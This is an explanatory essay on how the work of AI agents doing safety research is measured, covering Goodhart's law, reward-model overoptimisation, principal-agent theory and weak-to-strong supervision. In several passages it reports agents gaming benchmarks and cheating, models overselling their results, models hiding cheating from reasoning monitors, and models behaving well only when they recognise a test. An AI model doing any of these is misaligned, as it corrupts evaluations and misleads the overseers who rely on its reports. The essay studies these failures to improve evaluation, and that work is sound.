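# Evaluating AI systems that do safety research: measured proxies and unmeasured outcomes

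## What safety work AI systems now do, and what can be measured of it

AI safety research studies how AI systems can cause harm and how developers can prevent it. Much of it concerns alignment, getting a system to do what its developers and users intend. People used to do nearly all of this work, but AI systems now do a growing share, and the companies that build them expect to hand over more. An *automated researcher* is an AI agent that proposes ideas, runs experiments and reports results on a research problem with little human direction. Evaluators can fairly easily measure how much work such an agent does, but find it much harder to tell whether the work makes later AI systems safer.

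Most AI systems that do safety research are language models, programs trained on a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues. Developers then train the model further to act as an assistant, such as by answering questions and refusing some requests. This step is called *post-training*. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, which let it search the web, write code and start experiments.

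### A deception score

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had a team of five agents try to make a small open model, Gemma-2-2B, less deceptive. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent read earlier research, devised a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour and sent the result to a separate program for scoring. It could keep trying for up to 48 hours. The score came from MASK, a *benchmark* (a fixed set of test questions and marking rules) that tests whether a model lies under pressure.

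The agents raised the score. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an earlier account of the work by the same three researchers, names a second benchmark, DeceptionBench, which the agents never saw. The trained model beat the untrained one there too, and it behaved better in conversations with another AI system that made up new situations to tempt it. This is a good result by the usual standards of machine learning, but nobody knows yet whether a model that a company trains this way and releases would deceive its users less. Chen and colleagues call their evaluations only proxies for misbehaviour in deployment, and they did not check whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning (training by reward) on other tasks.

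The *outcome* is the goal of the work, in this case a released model that does not deceive its users. The MASK score is a *proxy*, a measurable substitute for that outcome. *Hill-climbing* means repeatedly changing a method and keeping whatever raises the score. An agent that does this may find ways to raise the score that the test's designers would reject, such as training the model on imitations of the test questions. This is called *gaming*, or reward hacking. One defence is a *held-out test*, such as DeceptionBench in this case, whose data and results the organisers keep from whoever develops the method. When no simple rule can grade an answer, researchers often use an *AI judge*, a second language model that grades it according to written instructions.

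### Origin of the plan

Plans to automate alignment research predate the systems that could carry them out. In March 2022 Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued that rather than solve the whole alignment problem themselves, people could build one system that was good enough at alignment research, and sufficiently aligned, to help with the rest. He called it a minimal viable product, the start-up term for the simplest version of a product worth having. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) stated much the same goal that August. In July 2023 OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team, led by Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". The team was to have a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then and four years to solve the core technical problems. In an AXRP interview that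 month, *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike described the aim as offloading as many alignment tasks as possible to an automated system. One early response, *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, welcomed the resources but doubted that the plan made the hard parts of the problem any easier. The team later collapsed, as Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* recounts, and Leike now leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic.

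### The tasks and what can be counted

According to Leike's January 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved*, Anthropic's Claude models were by then writing almost all of the research code, which people had mostly written by hand at the start of 2025. The models could run standard experiments with little help, and they read most of the transcripts, which are records of what a model under test wrote and did. Claude had also earned a passing grade in the alignment team's research brainstorming interview. This is one company's account of its own practices, and it gives far more information about how much work Claude does than about how good that work is.

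Of these tasks, training a model to stop a known failure is the easiest to score. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an agent that starts from a single example of a model's bad behaviour. The agent guesses what in the request triggers the behaviour, then tests the guess by generating 20 harmful requests of that type and 20 harmless ones that resemble them. After ten rounds, it retrains the model, adjusting the mix of examples and the training settings as results come in. It aims for a failure rate below 5%, a loss of at most 1% on tests of general ability, and as few needlessly defensive answers to harmless requests as possible.

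The results on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, depend heavily on the choice of test. On requests that the agent had generated and set aside, the retrained model failed 5.3% of the time. On an older sycophancy test from other researchers, the score (lower is better) fell from 68% to 42%. The two tests measure different things, so the figures are not directly comparable. But the first result alone would suggest that the problem was nearly gone, even though well over half of it remained by the second measure.

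Agents also help build the tests. Zhang and colleagues used a tool called Bloom to write their harmful requests, and OpenAI describes a method, LASER, in which reasoning models and simple classifiers together select the conversations most worth using in a safety evaluation. The scenarios are easy to count, but it is harder to establish whether they elicit behaviour that would also occur in real use. Agents can also spoil a test in ways that a human would not. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the hypothetical example of an agent that names a test file "scheming_test.py", so the model taking the test can recognise it as one.

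In a *behavioural audit*, an auditor, often an AI model, invents scenarios and tries to get the tested model to misbehave. A judge then scores what happens. In the deception case, the judge scored each conversation from 1 to 10 for its worst behaviour. Leike considers automated auditing the best alignment metric to date, but a very imperfect one.

AI systems also review the work of other AI systems. Chen and colleagues used a monitor to search their agents' records for cheating, and it found 39 cases among 1,601 methods, though the number it missed is unknown.

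The last task is writing up the research. In the same experiment, the agents wrote a short paper with at least five references on each method before testing it. The number of papers and references is a poor measure of whether a reader can rely on the papers. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, reports that current systems often oversell their work and play down its problems, mostly on larger and harder tasks. He bases this on his own experience rather than a controlled comparison, but it matters because readers most need an honest report on harder tasks.

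| Task | What people can count | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| Training fixes for known failures | Failure rate on a benchmark, before and after; losses on tests of general ability | A released model that fails less often with real users |
| Building evaluations | Scenarios written; share of them in which the tested model misbehaves | Scenarios that bring out what the model would do in real use |
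| Auditing models | The judge's marks; problems reported | Knowledge of the model's problems, including those nobody thought to look for |
| Reviewing transcripts and code | Items read; items flagged; flags that a second reader confirms | No serious problem slips through |
| Writing up results | Reports finished; mismatches between report and code | Reports that leave out nothing a reader needs in order to judge the claim |

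For auditing, reviewing and writing up, we lack a measure of what the system failed to find or mention. A longer list of audit findings doesn't show that the system missed less, because it could mean either that the auditor was more careful or that the audited model had more problems.

### Kinds of research, and crisp and fuzzy tasks

Much of safety research is less tidy than the tasks in the table. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) sorts research by how people evaluate it. In what he calls "number-go-up" work, the main question is whether some clear metric improved. Lowering a model's rate of sycophancy is an example, as is the deception case.

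Evaluating "normal science" takes more judgment, because the evaluator must decide whether the experiment was good and whether the explanation fits the data. One of Carlsmith's examples is a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, who trained a model against showing bad intentions in its written reasoning and found that this hid the cheating without removing it. No single score measures the value of that finding, but other researchers can repeat the experiment and test other explanations. Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly good record of judging such work, because they keep correcting their mistakes through experiments and mathematical proof.

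Carlsmith uses "conceptual research" to mean work on questions that neither experiment nor proof can settle before someone has to rely on the answer, so people have to think and argue. The 2018 proposal that two AI systems could debate in front of a human judge began as conceptual research, because the models of the time could hardly test it. A current example is the overall argument that a particular system is safe enough to release, which has to combine many separate results. The category depends on how people check the work, not on how clever it is. Einstein's theory of relativity is not conceptual in this sense, because its predictions could be tested.

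Leike draws a related distinction between individual tasks, which range from *crisp* to *fuzzy*, and Bowkis and colleagues adopt it. Success on a crisp task, such as writing the code that runs a deception benchmark, is verifiable, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a good score on that benchmark implies for a much more capable model, lacks clear criteria. Fuzzy tasks can still be easy. Most people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though few could write down the rule they use. Problems arise with what Bowkis and colleagues call *hard-to-supervise* tasks, which lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is also systematically flawed. Their example is the aether, which nineteenth-century physicists widely believed must carry light waves until experiments eventually corrected them.

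Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about handing over the experimental part of safety research. He hopes that automated researchers can do much of it, including experiments on how to judge conceptual work better. Bowkis and colleagues object that the experimental part can't be separated from the fuzzy part. An agent searching for a model's weaknesses has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the scenario and how to interpret an ambiguous reply, and those small decisions affect the large ones. Bowkis and colleagues fear that errors in these decisions could go unnoticed and affect the final judgement of whether a model is safe.

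Leike counts automated alignment research as a hard fuzzy task, and he admits that his team made little progress on such tasks despite working on them for much of 2025. But he points out that several areas of the field already have usable metrics, and that decisions of taste take up only a small fraction of researchers' time. Where models lack taste, he suggests, they could try very many things, and people could then filter the findings and have the most interesting ones replicated. Replication should work well against chance results, but less well against a mistake that every replication repeats. Filtering also requires people who can tell good findings from bad, and for a hard-to-supervise task those people are missing.

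The proposal *Benchmarking real work* notes that benchmarks contain too few fuzzy tasks because such tasks are expensive to grade. Benchmark scores may therefore overstate how well agents handle long pieces of real work.

### Why the outcome is hard to observe

In most engineering, people find out whether a safety measure works by testing it, as car makers do when they crash cars into a wall. Researchers who try to make AI more capable can likewise train a model, measure it and adjust. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* adds that capability is eventually checked from outside, for example by the revenue it brings in, whereas alignment has only fallible human judgement.

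Safety researchers worry most about how a capable system would behave when it has the chance to do serious damage. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can safely put a system in that position to test it. Testers therefore use simulated situations, such as one Leike mentions in which the model faces imminent shutdown unless humans come to harm. They also experiment on weaker models, whose mistakes do less harm. In both cases, someone has to judge how far the results apply to the real situation or the stronger model, and that judgement is fuzzy.

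Failures may also be rare. Suppose a model does something seriously wrong in one conversation out of 100,000. The benchmarks in the deception case and related experiments average about 200 questions each. If those questions resembled ordinary use, the chance of seeing at least one such failure on a benchmark of that size would be 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^200, or about 0.2%. At ten million conversations a day, the same model would produce about 100 such failures daily. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 100,000, testers would need roughly 300,000 conversations without a single failure. Testers can partly get round this by deliberately provoking the behaviour, but they need to know what to provoke. Chen and colleagues note that an agent has no benchmark to optimise against when a failure is new, or was too minor in earlier models for anyone to have built a test.

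Other failures may appear only after an agent has worked on its own for days, and half an hour of training followed by a fixed set of questions will not reveal them. Testing for them makes each trial so long that an automated researcher loses its main advantage, the ability to try hundreds of ideas. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

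A model may behave differently in tests than in use. Language models sometimes detect signs that they are being evaluated, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*, and a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will get a misleadingly good score. The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. Leike reports that Anthropic found a set of training data that made Claude Opus 4.5 much more aware of being evaluated. After the team removed it, the finished model was both less aware and less misaligned, whereas it should have looked more misaligned if awareness had been producing the good scores. His best guess is that the effect is real but small compared with the progress of 2025, though he does not claim to know about other companies' models. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher at the Astera Institute, told Transformer that good behaviour in a chatbot or a narrow assistant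 role is very little evidence about far more capable and independent models. Leike's result does not resolve that concern, because it comes from a model whose work people could still read and understand.

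## Why pressure on a measure pulls it away from the goal

If a laboratory gives a deception benchmark to a few dozen existing models, the models with better scores will probably also deceive their users less. That link can weaken once people choose training methods by the score or train a model to raise it. This problem is known as *Goodhart's law*, popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone relies on them for control.

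Some measures hold up well as targets, so the common version of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is too sweeping. It also doesn't explain why other measures fail. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms. In its basic model, every option has a value on the goal, G, and a value on the proxy, M. Whoever is choosing can't see G, so they accept any option whose M is above a threshold. *Goodhart distortion* is the weakening of the link between M and G when people select on M or try to raise it.

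### Four forms of distortion

*Regressional* distortion comes from noise. A high score usually reflects some real quality and some luck, so anyone who picks the highest score picks partly for luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents, gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. In safety research, this distortion occurs whenever an automated researcher tries many training methods on a small benchmark and keeps the one with the highest score.

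In *extremal* distortion, selection pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. Among ordinary assistants, a low rate of false statements is probably a sign of honesty. But a model that answers "I don't know" to almost everything also makes few false statements, and its score has little to do with honesty. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. Sometimes the proxy was an approximation that fitted only ordinary cases, like an AI judge that grades normal conversations accurately and strange ones badly. In other cases, the world works differently at the extreme. *Embedded Agency* compares regressional distortion to interpolation and extremal distortion to extrapolation. Extremal distortion is harder to anticipate, because behaviour can change sharply outside the range that anyone has observed.

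*Causal* distortion occurs when someone raises the proxy by a route that doesn't affect the goal. A teacher who alters pupils' grades raises the grades without teaching the pupils anything. Similarly, in the experiment by Baker and colleagues, training a model against writing down bad intentions removed a symptom of its cheating and hid the cheating. A less obvious case involves two measures with a shared cause. Two deception benchmarks may agree because both depend on how carefully a model follows instructions. If developers then train instruction-following directly, both scores rise, and the remaining differences come from other sources, so the benchmarks agree less than before. Manheim and Garrabrant make this argument about a teacher who coaches pupils in test-taking.

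*Adversarial* distortion needs a second agent whose aims differ from those of the person using the measure. In one version, called the "cobra effect", the incentive itself creates the problem. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a British bounty on dead ones. An automated researcher that games a benchmark fits this version if its developers reward it for the score. In another version, the aims differ from the start, as when a model recognises a test and behaves well only during it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, did not expect adversarial distortion in their experiments because their models were too weak for such strategies. By 2026, Chen and colleagues had occasionally caught their agents cheating, so at least the cruder kind now occurs in safety research.

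The remedy depends on which form is at work. Adding test questions reduces noise, but it would not have helped in the experiment by Baker and colleagues, where even a perfectly accurate count of written bad intentions would have missed the hidden cheating.

### The best of 150 methods

Noise alone can do a lot of damage, and in simple cases we can calculate how much. Let V be the true quality of a training method and Z the error in measuring it. Assume V and Z are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The score S = V + Z then has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41.

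Suppose an agent tries 150 methods and keeps the one with the highest score. The highest of 150 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.65, so the winning score averages 2.65 × 1.41, or about 3.7. To find how much of that is real, we need the expected quality of a method with a given score s:

E[V | S = s] = s × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(Z))

Gao and colleagues prove a slightly more general version of this rule. Here the two variances are equal, so the fraction is one half. The winner scored 3.7, but its expected true quality is about 1.9, and the rest of the score is noise. If someone measured the same method again with fresh noise, its score would drop to about 1.9 on average.

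The winner is still a good choice. A method picked at random has an average quality of zero, and even a perfect test would find a method of only about 2.65. The mistake would be to believe the 3.7. How big a mistake that is depends on how much the methods really differ compared with the size of the error:

| Standard deviation of true quality | Standard deviation of error | Winner's average score | Winner's average true quality |
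|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 2 | 5.9 | 1.2 |
| 0 | 1 | 2.6 | 0 |

The best score in the table, 5.9, comes from the noisiest test. In the bottom row, all the methods are equally good, so the whole apparent gain is noise. Such a gain could look quite convincing on a real benchmark. For example, 150 methods might have no effect on a model that has a 50% chance of lying on each answer, independently of the others. With 200 questions, the measured rate of lying would have a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points. The best of the 150 methods would appear, on average, to have cut lying from 50% to about 41%.

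More search makes the overstatement worse. With 1,500 methods instead of 150, and equal variances again, the winning score rises by about one point, but the winner's true quality rises by only about half a point. With this kind of error, an extra trial never lowers the winner's true quality on average.

*Embedded Agency* suggests that regressional distortion is the easiest form to correct, using Bayes' rule to shrink each score towards the average. If every method has the same amount of noise, shrinking corrects the estimates but leaves the ranking unchanged. If the noise differs, shrinking can change which method is chosen. For example, a method that scores 3.0 on a test with an error of 1 has an expected quality of 1.5, while one that scores 2.5 on a test with an error of 0.5 has an expected quality of 2.0 and is the better choice.

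Developers can also measure each method four times and average the results, which halves the standard deviation of the error and moves them from the second row of the table to the first. This only works for noise that changes from one run to the next. If a benchmark consistently gives higher scores to a certain style of answer, averaging won't remove that bias. An automated researcher can also rerun a method until it gets a lucky result, and a test loses validity as developers reuse it.

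### Heavy-tailed errors

The normal distribution makes very large errors extremely rare, but they may be more common in real scoring programs. Suppose that one method in a hundred happens to trigger a bug that adds ten points to its score, regardless of its quality, and everything else stays the same. With 150 methods, the chance that at least one triggers the bug is 1 − 0.99^150, or about 78%, and a method that triggers it will almost certainly win. If exactly one does, the winner's expected quality is close to zero, the same as for a method picked at random.

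Averaged over all cases, the bug lowers the winner's true quality from 1.9 to about 0.6. If the agent had tried only ten methods, the average would have been about 1.0, because ten methods rarely hit the bug. More search therefore produces a worse result here. A bug worth exactly ten points is still a fairly mild case, because an agent that tried many thousands of methods would find plenty with the bonus and could then choose the best among them.

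There is no such recovery when errors have a *heavy tail*, which means that the chance of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes what happens as the threshold for an acceptable score rises. If the error is independent of quality and its tail is heavy enough compared with that of true quality, the expected quality of the accepted options eventually falls back to the average for all options. The paper's title refers to this result. The intuition is that a very high score is more likely to come from one enormous error than from moderately large values of both quality and error. If the error is independent and its tail is thin enough, and quality has no upper limit, the expected quality of the accepted options rises without limit.

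The effect of selection also depends on how heavy the goal's tail is. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) considers errors that follow a power law, a common kind of heavy tail. If the error's tail is heavier than the goal's, higher scores among the top scorers go with lower true quality. If the goal's tail is heavier, selection remains useful, a case that *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes as benign. So a noisy test is less worrying in a field where a few methods are far better than the rest.

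The same issue comes up when developers train on a score instead of choosing by it. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they prefer, and training then pushes a language model towards answers with a high predicted reward. The reward model is a proxy for what people want. To stop the language model from drifting into strange territory where the proxy is unreliable, developers usually penalise the *KL divergence*, which measures how far its output probabilities have moved from the original ones:

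KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

P is the new probability of an answer and Q the old one. Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty can fail completely when the reward has a heavy tail. Suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³. If training changes the model so that one answer in a thousand has a reward above 1,000, the average reward goes up by about 1.5. The KL divergence is only about 0.013, because the old model already gave such answers one time in a billion. If the rewards followed a standard normal distribution instead, such answers would have been far rarer, and the KL divergence would be about 500. The other 999 answers are no better than before, so users gain nothing from the higher average.

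In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence, which penalizes a model much more heavily for making a rare answer far more likely. They prove that this penalty limits how much reward a model can gain even when the tail is heavy, and in their experiments it kept the proxy closer to the true reward than the KL penalty did. They also show that when a model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, that reward grows at most roughly like (log n)^(1/θ), where θ is 2 for normal-like tails and less than 1 for heavy ones. Going from 150 candidates to 1,500 multiplies that term by about 1.2 when θ is 2 and by about 2.1 when θ is one half. The result limits the damage an extreme error can do, but it doesn't guarantee that the chosen answer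 is good.

To test whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors, Kwa and colleagues used two open reward models to score 30,000 sequences of random text fragments and 16,000 answers from a chat model. Most of the results looked approximately normal, and one was ambiguous. They also searched for inputs with unusually high reward, but what they found was so improbable under the original model that using it 1% of the time would have added more than 13 units of KL divergence for almost no gain. That is mildly reassuring for those two models, but a scoring program that an automated researcher can inspect, rerun and possibly break could well have heavier-tailed errors.

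Thin tails alone don't guarantee the good results, which also require error and quality to be independent. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample. Suppose that a test measures very good and very bad options exactly, but measures middling ones with a lot of noise. The errors are normal and average zero at every level of quality. Yet the highest scores will go to middling options with large positive errors, because the scores of very good options are never inflated. Something similar could easily happen with a deception benchmark if a mediocre method produces odd, borderline answers that the judge finds hard to grade.

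### Over-optimised reward models

Gao and colleagues measured how far one can optimise against a reward model before the results get worse. Doing this directly would have required a very large number of human judgements, so they replaced the humans with a reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and treated its score as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

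They did this in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. In both cases they measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 150 answers corresponds to a d of about 2. The gain in gold score, R, followed these curves:

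Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how quickly the gold score improves at first, and β how strongly further optimisation offsets that improvement. The best-of-n curve is an upside-down parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this form using values of n up to 1,000, and it still fitted when they ran a new experiment with n up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimised further before the gold score fell. The size of the language model made little difference to how much it over-optimised.

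Simple normal noise can't explain the fall in the gold score, because with such noise the true quality never falls, as in the example with 150 methods. Gao and colleagues mainly suspected extremal distortion, meaning that the language model produced answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. Kwa and colleagues suggest that error and quality were not independent. The two explanations seem compatible, since answers that exploit features the proxy wrongly rewards may be both unusual and bad.

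Gao and colleagues also worked out what would happen if developers collected fresh labels and retrained the proxy k times during optimization. They assumed, without testing it, that the coefficients stay the same in each round and that the distances add up. The final gold score would then improve by β × d × log k. Retraining would counteract the decline that β describes, but not the ordinary noise reflected in α.

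Later work has confirmed the general pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds over-optimisation even in newer methods that train the language model directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. It uses GPT-4's preferences as the standard of quality. The reinforcement learning curve fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence itself. But a quadratic in d, the shape Gao and colleagues had found for best-of-n, fitted about equally well, so the data don't favour either formula.

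Gao and colleagues had no simple rule for how the amount of preference data affects the result. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) supply one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a much larger gold model, with 70 billion parameters, and varied the number of preference comparisons from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that any amount of selection achieved. This peak rose roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In its simplest form, the rule implies that doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take about a trillion comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted about as well as the square root of one, so the exact form is again uncertain, but the data clearly ruled out growth in proportion to the number of comparisons or to the square root of that number.

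The theory behind this result connects it to the 150 methods. Aouad and colleagues model optimisation as choosing among independent draws from a normal distribution using limited comparisons. The achievable gain depends on the smaller of the amount of optimisation, measured as KL divergence, and the logarithm of the amount of relevant data. Optimising much further than the data support risks over-optimisation. They tested this by selecting or reweighting sampled answers, and left actual training and human preferences to future work.

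A better check can avoid the decline. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), which argues for its own method of training on results checked against reality, compares two ways of choosing among candidate answers. When a learned model chose, the true reward peaked at around 512 candidates and fell to 0.10 at 2,048. When a program chose by executing the answers, the true reward kept rising, to 0.83. The paper concludes that reality is the only reward nobody can game. That is plausible where running the answer settles whether it is correct. A program can also run a deception benchmark flawlessly, but it checks only the answers to the benchmark's questions.

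All these experiments have the same limitation, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge. They measure the gap between the proxy and another score that the experimenters treat as the truth, but not the gap between that score and what people want. In safety research, this second gap may well be larger.

### When only one of two tasks is measured

In the examples so far, someone optimises a score that contains errors. Optimising a perfectly accurate score can also do harm if the score covers only part of the job. In a standard example from economics, a school pays teachers according to their pupils' results on a test of basic skills. The teachers then spend more time on basic skills and less on curiosity and creative thinking, which the test doesn't cover.

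Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) model this in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. An agent (the teacher) chooses how much effort to put into two tasks, t₁ and t₂. The principal (the school) receives a benefit B(t₁, t₂). The agent bears a cost C(t₁, t₂), which may be lowest at a positive amount of work, since people often enjoy their jobs up to a point. The principal sees only x = t₁ + ε, the effort on the measured task plus noise, and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus of *a* per unit of x.

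The shape of the cost function matters most. Write C₁₂ for how much an extra unit of effort on one task raises the marginal cost of effort on the other. If C₁₂ is positive, the tasks compete for the same time and attention. The agent earns nothing extra for the second task, so they work on it only until more effort would start to cost them something. When the bonus pulls them into the first task, that point comes sooner. Each extra unit of t₁ reduces t₂ by C₁₂/C₂₂, where C₂₂ is how fast the marginal cost of the second task rises with effort on that task. The best bonus is

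a = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the principal of a little more effort on the first and second tasks, C₁₁ is the first task's equivalent of C₂₂, r is the agent's aversion to risk, and σ² is the variance of the noise. The numerator is the value of more measured effort minus the value of the unmeasured effort it displaces. The denominator lowers the bonus further when measurement is noisy, because the agent then bears the risk of an unlucky result.

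Suppose, for example, that without a bonus the agent puts one unit of effort into each task, and that C₁₁ and C₂₂ are both 1 and C₁₂ is ½. A bonus of 0.6 raises effort on the measured task to 1.8 and lowers effort on the unmeasured one to 0.6. If both tasks are equally valuable (B₁ = B₂ = 1) and risk plays no role, the best bonus is ½, which is below the measured task's full value of 1. If the unmeasured task is worth twice as much as the measured one, the best bonus is zero. If it is worth three times as much, the principal should pay less for a higher score.

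Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider an extreme case in which the agent cares how much total work they do, but not how it is divided among tasks. Their example is a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless without those. Any bonus for speed, however small, moves all of the builder's attention to speed. The best contract is a fixed wage, even if the builder doesn't mind risk, because a builder paid this way is willing to divide the time as the owner asks.

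But strong incentives are sometimes appropriate. If C₁₂ is negative, working on one task makes the other easier, and the best bonus goes up. Besides setting pay, principals can restrict competing activities, or split the work so that one person does the easily measured tasks with strong incentives and another does the rest on a fixed wage.

### What plays the part of effort for an AI agent

An automated researcher has a measured task, such as raising a benchmark score, and unmeasured ones, such as checking whether the improvement is real and reporting its doubts. This looks like the teacher's situation, but it isn't obvious what corresponds to the teacher's effort.

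Computing time is the closest match. The agents in the deception experiment had limited time, so each hour they spent on a new method left less time to look for flaws in the last one. In this respect the tasks are close to perfect substitutes, as they were for the builder. If the benchmark score alone decides which method counts as best, an agent that aims at that score has little reason to spend time on checks.

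Training differs from the economic model because no fixed stock of effort has to move from one task to another. When developers reward an agent for high scores, they change its general tendencies, and the strength of that reward resembles the bonus. Training an agent to write correct code might also make it more careful in its reports, in which case the tasks are complements, but training it to raise scores by any available route might make it less honest elsewhere. Which of these happens has to be determined empirically, because it can't be derived from the economic model.

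Developers can also instruct an agent how to divide its time, as an owner might instruct a builder on a fixed wage. For example, they can tell it to spend a third of its time trying to refute its own result, and the only expense is the computing time. Whether the agent complies depends on its earlier training. If that training strongly favoured high scores, the instruction may have little effect, just as a teacher paid a large bonus for test scores may neglect creativity even when asked to encourage it.

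Other parts of the analogy fail. An AI agent isn't paid a wage, and the economic model's account of risk has no clear equivalent, although Holmstrom and Milgrom note that their main results don't depend on it. Developers can read an agent's full record of work, which few employers could do with a teacher, so some of what the economic model treats as unmeasured could be measured with enough effort. Developers can also run many copies, so they can easily have one agent look for improvements and another check them. This division helps less if both agents run on the same AI model and make the same mistakes.

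A more serious difference is in what the principal knows. In the model, the school knows how valuable creative thinking is, even though it can't measure how much each teacher provides, so it can set the right bonus. On a hard-to-supervise task, the people in charge may not know which unmeasured parts of the work matter, or that those parts exist. They could then choose a strong incentive in good faith and never notice what it displaced.

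### When a proxy survives pressure

A proxy can remain useful under considerable pressure if its errors are small compared with the real differences between methods. Developers can estimate part of the error by running the same method several times. If the results vary as much as they do between different methods, the ranking is mostly noise. Repeated runs won't reveal an error that stays the same each time, such as a judge's bias toward long answers.

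Large errors should also be very rare. One way to check is to compare the best score with the second best. In the example with normal errors, the best of 150 methods leads the second best by about half a point on average. In the version with the bug, the gap is about six points if only one method triggers it. A method far ahead of the rest may be a real breakthrough, but a scoring bug could produce the same lead, so someone should read the outputs before accepting the result. Capping the score limits how much a single error can contribute, but Kwa and colleagues point out that a cap causes problems where extreme results are real. For instance, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards has no incentive to avoid huge losses.

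Small, thin-tailed errors among existing models give little assurance if training can raise the proxy without changing the outcome. For example, training that makes a small model less willing to lie under pressure should improve both its MASK score and its behaviour with users, but training that teaches it the typical format of MASK questions improves only the score. Both can produce the same score, so to tell them apart developers have to look at the training method itself or at behaviour that the benchmark doesn't cover.

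The amount of search also matters, and is usually the easiest of these things to control. A score of 3.7 from a single method is strong evidence of quality or of a bug, but the same score from the best of 150 methods is about what ordinary variation would produce. Readers can adjust for this only if researchers report how many methods they tried, including the failures. With an automated researcher, even an honest count may understate the search, because the calculation for 150 methods assumes independent attempts, and an agent that studies its earlier scores can steer each new attempt towards whatever the test rewards.

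## A research problem with a single score: weak-to-strong supervision

In April 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an experiment by Wen, Qiu and colleagues in which nine AI agents worked on an alignment problem that has a single numerical score. The problem, *weak-to-strong supervision*, is how to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to teach it. The agents searched for training methods and could score as many attempts as they liked. Their best score was about four times what two human researchers had achieved. The winning method did almost as well on mathematics and about half as well on code. Another of the agents' methods was tried on one of Anthropic's own models and produced no clear gain.

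### Turning the problem into a number

Reinforcement learning from human feedback only works if people can tell good answers from bad. They may not be able to when a far more capable model writes, say, a million lines of complicated code. Nobody could experiment on such a model in 2023, when Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI wrote *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, so they used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman system. Two of the researchers, Jan Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, later worked on Anthropic's experiment.

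The procedure starts with the small model, the teacher. Researchers train it on correct answers to some task and measure its accuracy. The teacher then labels new examples, making mistakes as it goes, and the researchers train the large model, the student, on those labels. They also train a separate copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it can do with perfect supervision. That copy's accuracy is the ceiling. *Performance gap recovered* (PGR) is the share of the gap between teacher and ceiling that the student closes. In the notation of *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025):

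PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

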